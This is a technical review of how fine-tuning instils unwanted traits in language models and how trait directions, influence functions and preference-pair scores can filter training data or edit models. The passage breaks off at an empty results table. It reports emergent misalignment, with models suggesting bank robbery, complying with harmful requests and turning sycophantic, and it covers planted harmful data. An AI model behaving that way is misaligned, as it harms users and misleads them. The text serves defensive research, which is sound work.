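# Removing unwanted traits from fine-tuned language models: screening the training data or editing the model

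## Background: how fine-tuning instils traits and how directions represent them

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers use it to turn the model into an assistant, and companies use it to fit that assistant to a narrower job. The model can also acquire unwanted traits in the process. It may become sycophantic, flattering users and going along with their mistakes, or turn malicious on subjects unrelated to the training data. The two main remedies are to remove the training examples that instil the trait and train again, or to edit the finished model. Both can use a direction in the model's internal activations that represents the trait.

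### How fine-tuning works

Before fine-tuning, a model is pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. At this stage, it can continue a document in almost any voice. Later training teaches it to play one character, the helpful assistant, as Lu, Gallagher and colleagues describe in *The Assistant Axis* (2026).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) covers three common forms of fine-tuning. The simplest is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, with the same loss function as in pretraining. They usually mask the prompts so that the model learns only from the answers. If the example answers flatter the user, the training makes flattery more probable.

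Preference training works on pairs. For each prompt $x$ the dataset holds an accepted answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The most prominent method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from how far training has shifted the log-probability of an answer $y$:

$$s(y) = \log P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $P_{\text{new}}$ is the probability of the answer under the model in training and $P_{\text{old}}$ its probability under a frozen reference model, normally the starting point. DPO then minimises the average over the dataset of

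$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big)$$ The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the balance between fitting the preferences and staying close to the reference. The loss falls when the accepted answer has gained more probability than the rejected one, each measured against the reference. A trait can therefore enter through the contrast: no single answer need look sycophantic, so long as the accepted answers are on average a little more flattering than the rejected ones.

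Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers instead of example answers. The model generates several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a reward model (a second network trained on human preferences) or a simple check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Because the model generates the answers during training, anyone screening the data beforehand can inspect only the prompts and the grader.

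Fine-tuning can update every weight of the model, which is called full fine-tuning, or it can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model uses $W' = W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found in its experiments that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when a dataset exceeded the capacity of the added matrices.

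### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can give a model a trait that appears on subjects far from the training data. In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten ways to get money quickly. The fine-tuned model's list opened with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money, whereas the original GPT-4o's list opened with freelance work, selling valuables and short consulting jobs.

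Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call this emergent misalignment. They had discovered it a year earlier with a different dataset of 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. GPT-4o fine-tuned on this dataset gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. GPT-4.1, the newest model they tried, did so about 50% of the time.

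In their control experiments, training on secure code did not have the effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the example had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching purposes. The vulnerabilities alone therefore cannot explain the effect, and Betley and colleagues suspect that it depends on the intent the answers seem to imply. If they are right, a reviewer who judges each answer without the request that prompted it could miss what makes it harmful as training data.

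Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the source of the car-maintenance example, used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 queries in each of eight domains, including health, law and personal finance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer for each. Training on either kind of wrong answer produced broad misalignment. The subtle errors produced slightly more of it than the obvious ones, which is a problem for anyone hoping to catch bad data by eye. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The reasoning model o3-mini became misaligned in several domains when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers, even though the grader supplied only a score.

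Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations. One is that fine-tuning erodes the safety behaviour that earlier training put in place. This may be part of the cause, but not all of it, because Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model that had never had safety training. Another explanation, from Soligo and colleagues, is that general misalignment is easier to learn than the narrow kind because it takes a smaller change to the weights and gives a more stable solution.

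The explanation most relevant to trait directions involves personas. Pretraining data is full of villains, swindlers and cynics, and a model has to represent such characters to predict their text well. On this view, training on harmful answers strengthens an existing representation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds a second process, in which the fine-tuned model loses some of its ability to keep different personas distinct. Its experiments include much larger and newer models, up to Qwen3.5-397B.

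In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those most closely tied to the misaligned personas and retrieved stories of villainy and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers derived from the same content did. This complicates the persona account and suggests that the form of the training data matters as well as its subject.

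### Building a trait direction

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each modify it. The vectors that the layers output are the model's activations. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model used in many experiments on this topic, has 28 layers, so it produces 28 of these vectors for every token it reads or writes.

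Concepts often correspond to directions in this space. Lambert traces the idea to Word2vec, an early method for representing words as vectors, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A trait direction applies the same arithmetic to character, and its usual name is then a persona vector. Chen and colleagues introduced the standard recipe in 2025, and later papers have re-run it with small variations:

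1. Researchers write a short description of the trait, from which a language model drafts pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other for its opposite. The model under study then answers the same questions under both; *Persona Matters* (2026) used 20 questions per trait.
2. A second model acts as judge and rates each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) kept a pair only if the answer under the trait prompt scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored less. This step is needed because a model with instructions to be evil may refuse, and a refusal is no sample of evil.
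3. The researchers run the surviving answers through the model, record the activations at each layer and average them over the tokens of the answer, leaving out the prompt.
4. They subtract the mean for the answers without the trait from the mean for the answers with it.

For layer $\ell$ the result is

$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \mathbf{m}_\ell^{\text{with}} - \mathbf{m}_\ell^{\text{without}}$$

Each $\mathbf{m}_\ell$ is the mean activation for one group of answers, either those with the trait or those without it. For a group of $n$ answers, it equals $(\mathbf{a}_1 + \dots + \mathbf{a}_n)/n$, where $\mathbf{a}_k$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ averaged over the tokens of answer $k$.

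Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the two means were (3, 5) with the trait and (1, 5) without it. The difference is (2, 0). The second number, which might track the topic, cancels because both sets of answers respond to the same questions. Anything else that the two prompts change does not cancel. If the evil answers are also shorter or more theatrical, the direction will partly reflect that too, and a judge that checks only for evil will not prevent it.

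The recipe gives one vector per layer, so researchers have to choose which one to use. According to Lambert, the usual rule is to choose the layer where adding the vector changes behaviour most. *Persona Matters* instead used a layer about halfway through each model, and *Persona Vectors in Games* used layer 20 of 28.

To read off how strongly a trait is present in some new activation $\mathbf{a}$, one scales the direction to length one and takes the dot product:

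$$p = \mathbf{a} \cdot \frac{\mathbf{v}_\ell}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_\ell \rVert}$$

This number is the projection. In the toy case an activation of (4, 7) has a projection of 4, whatever its second number is.

Some evidence suggests that such directions exist before fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues used a similar procedure to compute vectors for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with 1,200 answers per role, and then looked for the main axes along which the roles differ. For Gemma 2 27B, they compared the finished assistant with its base model and found nearly identical axes. They infer that the axes come from pretraining. This inference is slightly weaker because the base model processed answers that the assistant version had written, so the experiment shows that the base model distinguishes these characters when it reads them, but doesn't show that it would play them. Still, the result fits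 the idea that fine-tuning moves a model along directions it already has.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Unlike the recipe above, a sparse autoencoder can find directions without starting from a named trait. It is a separate, simpler network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature. Researchers work out what a feature means only after training, by reading the passages on which it is most active, and they can often name it.

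Wang and colleagues trained such a network on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer and obtained 2.1 million features. To find the features involved in emergent misalignment, they compared each one's average activity on a fixed set of prompts before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 with notable increases. They added each of these to the model's activations to see whether it produced misaligned answers, and kept ten. They named the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature. It responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a fictional villain.

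A feature of this kind is a vector in the same space as a persona vector, and researchers can add or subtract it in the same way, but they find it differently. The difference of means used for a persona vector captures the one trait that researchers chose to describe, mixed with whatever else the prompts changed. A dictionary of features can reveal traits that nobody was looking for, but researchers first have to train the autoencoder and then search through its features.

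### Measuring the trait

Most comparisons of remedies use a trait score and a coherence score. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) follows the protocol of Chen and colleagues. The fine-tuned model answers 20 open-ended questions designed to bring out the trait, ten times each. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rates every answer from 0 to 100 against a description of the trait. For evil, the description covers actively seeking to harm, manipulate or cause suffering. Each rating is the mean of the numbers GPT-4.1-mini might output, weighted by their probabilities. If 80 has a probability of 0.7 and 90 has a probability of 0.3, the rating is 83. The trait score is the average rating over all 200 answers.

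Coherence is scored with a separate rubric, based only on whether the answer is well formed and fits its context, so even a thoroughly malicious answer can be fully coherent. Without this second score, a remedy that damaged the model until it produced gibberish could look successful, because gibberish would not be scored as evil.

Studies of emergent misalignment often report the percentage of answers that count as misaligned instead of a trait score. Wang and colleagues use 44 prompts and count an answer as misaligned only if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. A misalignment rate of 20% is different from a trait score of 20, which could come from one answer in five showing the trait to an extreme degree or from every answer showing it slightly. Results can also be unreliable when the same judging model selects the answers that define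 a direction and scores the final result, because an error in how it understands the trait will affect both steps and will not be detectable from the scores.

### When to use a direction, and how to compare the options

Researchers can use a trait direction before, during or after training. Before training, they can score each example by its projection onto the direction, or by the projection difference, which subtracts the projection of the answer the model would otherwise have given. They then drop the high-scoring examples and train from the earlier checkpoint. During training, they can use preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction to the activations so that the weights do not have to learn the trait, and stop adding it when training ends. After training, they can steer the model by subtracting a multiple of the direction from the activations as it runs, or use ablation,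 which removes the activations' whole component along the direction.

Several criteria help to choose among these methods. A reliable method lowers the trait score across different models, datasets and traits while preserving coherence and the intended skill. Methods also differ in how much computing time and human labour they need, and in how much useful training data a filter discards along with the bad. Another criterion is whether a method covers traits that nobody named in advance, for which there may be no direction to compute.

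The last test, cause, is whether a method removes what produced the trait or leaves it in the weights and suppresses it. Opinions about editing differ most on this test. Kaczér and colleagues left steering with sparse autoencoder features out of their comparison of defences because it acts on a model that has already become misaligned. Someone who only needs well-behaved answers from a model on their own servers may not mind if the cause stays in the weights. It matters much more to a developer who releases the weights, because anyone who downloads them can turn the steering off.

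## How a direction scores training examples

Researchers can score a training example with a trait direction in several ways. The raw projection measures how strongly the training answer shows the trait. The projection difference measures how much more strongly that answer shows the trait than the answer the model would have given anyway. Concept Influence estimates how much training on the example would strengthen the trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) introduced this estimate in *Concept Influence* and argued that the two projection scores are simplified versions of it.

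### The raw projection

The raw projection is the ordinary projection, applied to a training example. The developer runs a prompt $x$ and its training answer $y$ through the model before fine-tuning and projects the answer's average activation, $\mathbf{a}(x,y)$, onto the trait direction $\mathbf{v}$, scaled to length one:

$$s_{\text{raw}} = \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a}(x,y)$$

Kowal and colleagues call this the Vector Filter. It requires the least compute of the scores because the model processes the dataset only once and generates no text.

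The weakness of this score is that it measures what an answer contains rather than what the model would learn from it. A villain's monologue in a play may project strongly onto an "evil" direction, but fine-tuning on it would change the model little if the model would already have written a similar monologue on request.

The subject of an example also affects its activations. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gave a model about 950 situations involving social pressure under four system prompts, three for different kinds of sycophancy and one neutral. Activations for the same situation under two different prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length one, and is 1 when they point the same way.) The similarity was nearly the same for two different situations under the same prompt, which suggests that all the activations share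 a large common component. A component common to every example would not change a ranking by raw projection, but one that varies with the subject would. Subtracting the activation for the same situation under the neutral prompt removes both.

### The projection difference

The projection difference applies this kind of subtraction to training data. The developer gives the model each training prompt, lets it write its own answer $y'$, and computes the activations for both answers:

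$$s_{\text{diff}} = \mathbf{v} \cdot [\mathbf{a}(x,y) - \mathbf{a}(x,y')]$$

A positive score means the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer does. Chen and colleagues proposed this version in their work on persona vectors.

A toy example with two-number activations shows how much the two scores can differ. The direction is $\mathbf{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. In the first training example, a user asks how to settle an argument with a neighbour, and the answer recommends threats. In the second, a user asks for a villain's speech, and the answer provides it.

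| Training example | Training answer | Model's own answer | Raw projection | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | (2, 1) | (1.5, 0.25) | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Villain's speech | (3, 1.5) | (2.9, 1.5) | 3.0 | 0.06 |

The bad advice has a raw projection of $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0$. The model's own answer to the neighbour question has a projection of 1.1, so the difference is 0.9. The speech has a higher raw projection of 3.0, but the model's own speech has a projection of 2.94, so the difference is only 0.06. A developer who could drop only one of these examples would therefore drop the speech when ranking by raw projection, but the bad advice when ranking by difference.

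The subtraction has drawbacks. The model has to write an answer to every prompt, which takes longer than reading an existing answer. The answer it writes is a single random sample, so an unusually mild or harsh one will shift the score. The score is also meant to find examples that would make the model worse than it is now. If the model is already sycophantic, an equally sycophantic training answer scores near zero, even though it may help preserve the trait.

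A developer can also subtract the projection of a truthful dataset instead of that of the model's own answers. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowingly Wrong* to score whole datasets of false claims, each against a matching dataset that stated the truth. They built two false datasets for each of 12 facts, one by telling the model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, and the other by describing a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers.

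Both kinds of false dataset scored above their true controls on the directions for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. Ordinary content filters flagged very little of the false data. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset. But the two kinds scored about the same, even though training on the first kind caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The score therefore detected falsehood but did not predict how much harm it would do. The same is probably true when the model's own answer is the baseline, since that answer would often resemble the true control on these questions.

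### Concept Influence

Unlike the two projection scores, Concept Influence involves training, because it builds on influence functions, a tool from robust statistics for estimating how a trained model would change if one example had counted for slightly more or less. Retraining without the example would measure its effect directly, but Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that this would take one training run per example, which is infeasible for a large model.

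An influence function replaces the retraining with calculus. Suppose training has found the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss, and the developer then gives the example $z = (x,y)$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The best weights shift at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the example. It points in the direction in weight space that makes the training answer less likely, and the minus sign reverses it. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves in each direction. An example moves a weight further when the rest of the data constrains that weight less. For a single weight with a gradient of 2, a curvature of 4 gives a shift of $-0.5$ per unit of $\varepsilon$, and a curvature of 0.5 gives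 $-4$.

The next step is to choose what the shift should be measured on. Ordinary influence functions use the loss on some test answer. Kowal and colleagues instead use the projection of a test text $q$ onto the trait direction, $f(\theta) = \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a}(q;\theta)$. By the chain rule, the influence of the example on the trait is

$$I_{\mathbf{v}}(z) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

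A positive value means that giving the example more weight would increase the trait's projection on the test text.

Computing this score therefore requires the direction, the training example, the test text, a trained model and an estimate of that model's Hessian. Kowal and colleagues chose test texts by sampling answers from the fine-tuned model and ranking them by trait score, then averaged the gradients over up to five of the worst. Computing the score this way requires a first round of fine-tuning, whereas both projection scores need only the original model.

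One example shows why Concept Influence uses a direction instead of the test answer. When asked about revenge, a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on extreme opinions recommended buying a weapon and added remarks about identity verification, privacy and free speech. The training data was then grouped by sparse autoencoder feature. The groups that ordinary influence functions ranked as most influential concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while those that Concept Influence ranked highest concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Ordinary influence functions use the loss on the whole answer, which depends on every word in it, so many of the examples they find have more to do with the answer's wording than with its malice.

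Influence functions are also approximations. The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which large networks rarely do, and the Hessian is too large to invert exactly. Researchers use an approximate Hessian and make it invertible by adding a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal, which is called damping. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that such fixes shift the estimate away from the effect of removing an example. When they tested ordinary influence functions on GPT-2-style models, the highest-ranked training sentences were relevant on average but did not always have the property under test.

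### From Concept Influence to the projection difference

Kowal and colleagues reach the projection difference from Concept Influence in three simplifying steps, each of which discards some information. They begin by using the chain rule to express both gradients in terms of activations. Let $J_q$ be the matrix of derivatives of the test text's activation with respect to the weights (its Jacobian), $J_z$ the same matrix for the training example, and $\mathbf{g} = \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} L(z)$ the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. Then

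$$\nabla_\theta f = J_q^{\top}\mathbf{v}, \qquad \nabla_\theta L(z) = J_z^{\top}\mathbf{g}$$

The expression for the loss leaves out the weights above the chosen layer. This is harmless once the Hessian is dropped, because those weights cannot affect the test text's activation at that layer.

The first simplification is to replace the Hessian by the identity matrix:

$$I_{\mathbf{v}}(z) \approx -\mathbf{v}^{\top} J_q J_z^{\top}\, \mathbf{g}$$

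This discards the curvature, which the inverse Hessian captures. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) explains that the inverse Hessian gives less weight to changes that would strongly alter the model's predictions on other data, so it favours examples that strengthen the trait without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. Without it, an example that disturbs the model broadly can score as high as one that affects only the trait.

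How much this matters depends on the damping. With $\lambda = 100$, the curvatures of 4 and 0.5 from the earlier example become 104 and 100.5, so the damped Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) found something like this in models that handle both images and text. Applying one standard curvature estimate left the direction of the test gradient almost unchanged, with an alignment of 0.987. In such a case, replacing the Hessian with the identity changes little, mainly because the damping has already removed most of the curvature's effect.

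The second simplification removes the Jacobians. Their product, $M = J_q J_z^{\top}$, describes how a change to the weights that moves the activation on the training example would also move the activation on the test text. Setting $M$ to the identity leaves

$$I_{\mathbf{v}}(z) \approx -\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{g}$$

The formula no longer includes the test text, so it cannot estimate whether what the model learns from a training example generalises. If an example adjusted only weights that have no effect on the test text, $M$ would be zero and so would the influence, but with $M$ set to the identity, the example keeps its full score. This is probably the most serious loss, since emergent misalignment involves behaviour carrying over from one subject to another. It may help explain why both projection scores became less reliable in Kowal and colleagues' experiments when the training data were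 faulty maths solutions, which are very different from questions that test for evil.

The third simplification replaces the gradient with a difference between two answers. The vector $-\mathbf{g}$ is the direction in which the activation would have to move to make the training answer more likely. If the model would currently write $y'$ and training pushes it towards $y$, then one might expect that movement to lead roughly from the activation for $y'$ to the activation for $y$:

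$$-\mathbf{g} \;\propto\; \mathbf{a}(x,y) - \mathbf{a}(x,y')$$

Taking the dot product with $\mathbf{v}$ gives the projection difference. Kowal and colleagues include the minus sign in their general formula for influence but omit it from the steps that follow. The sign is necessary because $\mathbf{g}$ points away from the training answer. Without it, the most harmful examples would score lowest.

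This step is an analogy more than a proof. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while the two answers may be far apart and differ in length, wording and subject as well as in the trait. Some evidence supports reading the gradient this way. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also treat the gradient at a layer as a description of how the model's representation should change to produce the training answer. They combined it with the activation itself to trace harmful behaviour back to examples they had planted in a clean dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B, over 98% of the 100 highest-ranked examples were planted, compared with 56% for the best method based on weight gradients. This shows that activations and their gradients are useful for tracing behaviour to training data, but not that the gradient matches the gap between two answers.

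Grant and colleagues measured $-\mathbf{g}$ directly on "evil" training data and found that, without any defence, it pointed towards the evil persona vector, as expected, but only slightly. With a neutral prompt added to the data, the average cosine was 0.0145, so nearly all of the gradient lay in other directions.

Also dropping $\mathbf{a}(x,y')$ gives the raw projection. This removes the model's starting point, so the raw projection cannot be used to distinguish an answer that would teach the model something new from one it would already have given.

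In practice, the scores that use the trait direction are related. Across four datasets, Kowal and colleagues found that these scores nearly always correlated more strongly with one another than the two projection scores did with ordinary influence functions. Whether a score uses a direction or a test answer therefore seems to affect the ranking considerably, even before curvature is considered.

### Scoring preference pairs

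Because DPO trains on the contrast between two answers, a score for the accepted answer alone would miss part of what the model learns. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) adapts the projection difference to this case, with the rejected answer in place of the model's own. For a pair with accepted answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the researchers compute

$$\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{a}(x,y_c) - \mathbf{a}(x,y_r)$$

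They compare this vector with a behaviour vector $\mathbf{b}$. They derive $\mathbf{b}$ from a change that training has already caused, whereas a persona vector starts from a written description of a trait. They tested this on OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after DPO. The earlier checkpoint refused harmful requests. After DPO, the model often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". When one request asked it to spread false information about a competitor, it complied 95% of the time with the instruction and never without it.

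To build the behaviour vector, the researchers generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 on which the model complied only after DPO and only with a formatting instruction. They ran both checkpoints' answers through the earlier checkpoint and averaged the differences:

$$\mathbf{b} = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150} \big[\mathbf{a}(x_i, y_i^{\text{after}}) - \mathbf{a}(x_i, y_i^{\text{before}})\big]$$

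The score of a pair is the cosine between the two vectors:

$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

As a check, they added the behaviour vector to the earlier checkpoint's activations. This made the checkpoint comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction but had almost no effect on its responses to those without one, so the vector had captured this specific behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

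The ranking itself was less specific, and seems to separate compliance from refusal whether or not the refusal was sensible. In the five highest-scoring pairs, with cosines of 0.57 to 0.59, the accepted answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest, the roles were reversed. The accepted answer in one of the highest-scoring pairs was a poem mocking a public figure's looks. In one of the lowest, the accepted answer refused to write a sarcastic review of a children's programme, which many people would want a model to write.

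The cosine also doesn't account for how far apart the two answers are, so a pair whose answers hardly differ can rank high. In the toy example, the gap for the villain's speech is (0.1, 0). Its dot product with the direction is 0.06, but its cosine is 0.6, because the cosine scales every gap to length one.

A more basic limitation is that the score can only screen data for a second training run. The behaviour vector requires answers from before and after training, so a developer has to train once on the unfiltered data, notice the bad behaviour, build the vector and then go back to the earlier checkpoint. Replacing $\mathbf{b}$ with an ordinary persona vector would allow screening before the first run, but only for a trait that someone had thought to describe.

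Another way to avoid the first run is to use a system prompt instead of a direction. In logit-linear selection, a method from Aden-Ali and colleagues, a model reads each answer with and without a system prompt $s$ that describes the trait. The shift in log-probability is

$$\Delta(y) = \log P(y \mid x, s) - \log P(y \mid x)$$

A pair's score is $\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)$, divided by the combined length of the answers. A high score means the prompt favours the accepted answer over the rejected one, which suggests that training on the pair would have an effect like the prompt's.

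Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried both kinds of pair score on a model from the next generation, OLMo 3 7B. After DPO, the model became much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Neither score identified a set of pairs responsible for the change, and removing the 60,000 pairs that ranked highest against the behaviour vector made little difference. They computed the vector slightly differently, running each answer through the checkpoint that had written it. Their vector therefore includes changes in how the model processes text as well as in what it writes, which may have made it match the training pairs less well. However, they attributed the failure to the data, in which they found no overt examples of the behaviour. The accepted answers were no more agreeable than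 the rejected ones on average, and the trait seemed to come from very small differences spread over the whole dataset.

### Choosing what to do with the scores

None of these scores has a natural cut-off. The size of a projection depends on the model, the layer and the direction, so a score of 2.0 can't be interpreted on its own. Researchers usually rank the examples and try several cut-offs. Goodfire removed the 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 highest-scoring pairs from a dataset of 378,000, so the largest cut was about 8% of the data. For one real dataset, Kowal and colleagues kept only the lowest-scoring examples, in one case 5% of the total.

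The right cut-off depends on how rare the bad examples are. About 2 to 3% of the assistant conversations in the dataset that Kowal and colleagues cut so heavily are toxic. Suppose 2,000 examples in a dataset of 100,000 are bad, and a cut-off flags 90% of the bad examples and 5% of the good ones. It flags 1,800 bad examples and 4,900 good ones, so nearly three quarters of the examples the developer removes are harmless. Filtering would be less precise here than in experiments on artificial datasets where half the examples are bad.

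The simplest response to a flagged example is to drop it and retrain from the earlier checkpoint. With preference pairs, the developer can also swap the labels, so that the model learns to prefer the rejected answer. Swapping reverses the vector $\mathbf{d}$, so a pair that scored 0.58 now scores $-0.58$ and pushes the model away from the behaviour. In Goodfire's experiments, swapping reduced the harmful behaviour more than dropping did. Swapping makes sense when the labels are wrong, as when the accepted answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses. If the accepted answer was preferable for some other reason, such as better reasoning, swapping makes the model worse in that respect, and Goodfire saw a small drop in mathematical ability.

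A developer can also remove all the data from a source. Twenty language models wrote the answers in the OLMo 2 dataset. Goodfire calculated what share of each model's accepted answers appeared among the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs, then removed every pair in which any of the four models with the largest shares had written either answer. Pooling scores by source averages out some of the error in individual scores, but it also discards many harmless pairs. The choice of score still matters, because each of the four ranking methods that the researchers tried led to a different set of four models.

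When a trait is spread as thinly across the training examples as the one in OLMo 3, it may only be useful to act on the source of the examples. In about half of that dataset, Qwen3-32B wrote all the accepted answers and a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues found the larger model 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user's objection. When they repeated the training with other pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates predicted much of the variation in how sycophantic the trained model became ($R^2 = 0.76$). A developer can measure that ratio before generating any training data, without using a trait direction or scoring examples.

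## What happens when flagged data is removed and the model retrained

A score is useful for filtering only if a model trained without the flagged examples shows less of the trait. Researchers check this by retraining. Some also retrain without the lowest-scoring examples, which should make the trait worse. Results vary widely. One method removed most of a harmful behaviour from OLMo 2 but made almost no difference to a different behaviour in OLMo 3.

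### Datasets with planted bad examples

Kowal and colleagues tested four datasets, each made up of half good and half bad examples. The first contained survey questions about politics, with bad answers full of invented statistics and conspiracy theories. The second contained medical questions, where a bad answer might recommend skipping every third insulin dose. The third contained code with and without security holes, and the fourth contained school maths problems with right and wrong solutions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, ranked the examples with four scores (the two projection scores, Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions), and retrained the model after removing different amounts of data.

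On every dataset, removing the highest-scoring examples could substantially lower the model's "evil" score, though not every scoring method worked on every dataset. Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples often produced a more evil model than training on the whole mixture. On the code dataset, training on the full mixture gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and training on the top-scoring subset gave a score roughly ten times as high. A small part of the bad half of the mixture therefore seems to cause much of the harm, and the good half probably offsets some of it.

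Concept Influence gave the best results for "evil" on all four datasets. The projection scores beat ordinary influence functions on political opinions and medical advice, but they did worst on the maths mistakes. The raw projection sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than the scores that use gradients. In one of the wrong maths solutions, a girl sells half as many clips in May as in April, and the answer doubles the number instead of halving it. That text contains nothing malicious for an "evil" direction to detect. Scores that use gradients can still flag it because they estimate how training on the example would change the model's other answers.

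The ranking of the methods changed with the trait and the model. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference was the best score on the opinion and medical datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because the model was already slightly sycophantic, so subtracting its own answer helped isolate the examples that would make it more so. On Llama-3.1-8B, the raw projection worked well, and ordinary influence functions did worse than all the scores that use a direction. Training on the insecure code didn't misalign Llama, so there was no misalignment for filtering to prevent.

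Better methods may exist for handling data that looks unlike the trait. *PRISM* (2026) describes an influence method that represents the unwanted behaviour as pairs of answers, one bad and one good, to the same prompt. It gives more weight to pairs where the model more strongly prefers the bad answer. The paper tests the method on Qwen3-14B, using data mixtures that contain insecure code or maths mistakes. After filtering and retraining, the full method gave a lower dishonesty rate than every version that left out part of the design in seven of eight settings. Contrasting two answers probably helps for the same reason it helps when building a trait direction.

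### Filtering ordinary assistant data

Real datasets rarely contain so many bad examples. Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2-7B, on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They chose this older model because the base version of Qwen2.5 already followed instructions well, which would have hidden any benefit from the training.

Training on all the data raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67. It also raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The researchers then trained on only the examples that each method ranked as safest. The best result came from the raw projection, which takes the least compute of the scores. A model trained on the 5% of the data that this method ranked safest also scored 67 on MT-Bench, but its evil score was 0.8, so filtering avoided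 about five sixths of the increase.

The absolute change is only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Some of it may come from using less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of training data. The ranking probably helped too, because the raw projection did better overall than the other scores.

Keeping the safest 5% is also easier than finding the 2 to 3% of conversations that are toxic, because the ranking can be quite noisy as long as few toxic examples end up in the 5% that is kept. But this only works if a small fraction of the data is enough to teach the skill. It was enough to teach a base model to follow instructions, much of which is learning a format. It is less likely to be enough when the dataset teaches new facts or a difficult technique.

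### A harmful behaviour from ordinary preference training

Goodfire's experiment is a stronger test, because nobody planted the behaviour. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction. The researchers made three altered versions of the preference data, repeated the DPO training on each, and tested the resulting models on 120 such requests from real chatbot conversations. They used GPT-5-mini to measure how often the answers were harmful.

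| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers | Measured side effects |
|---|---|---|
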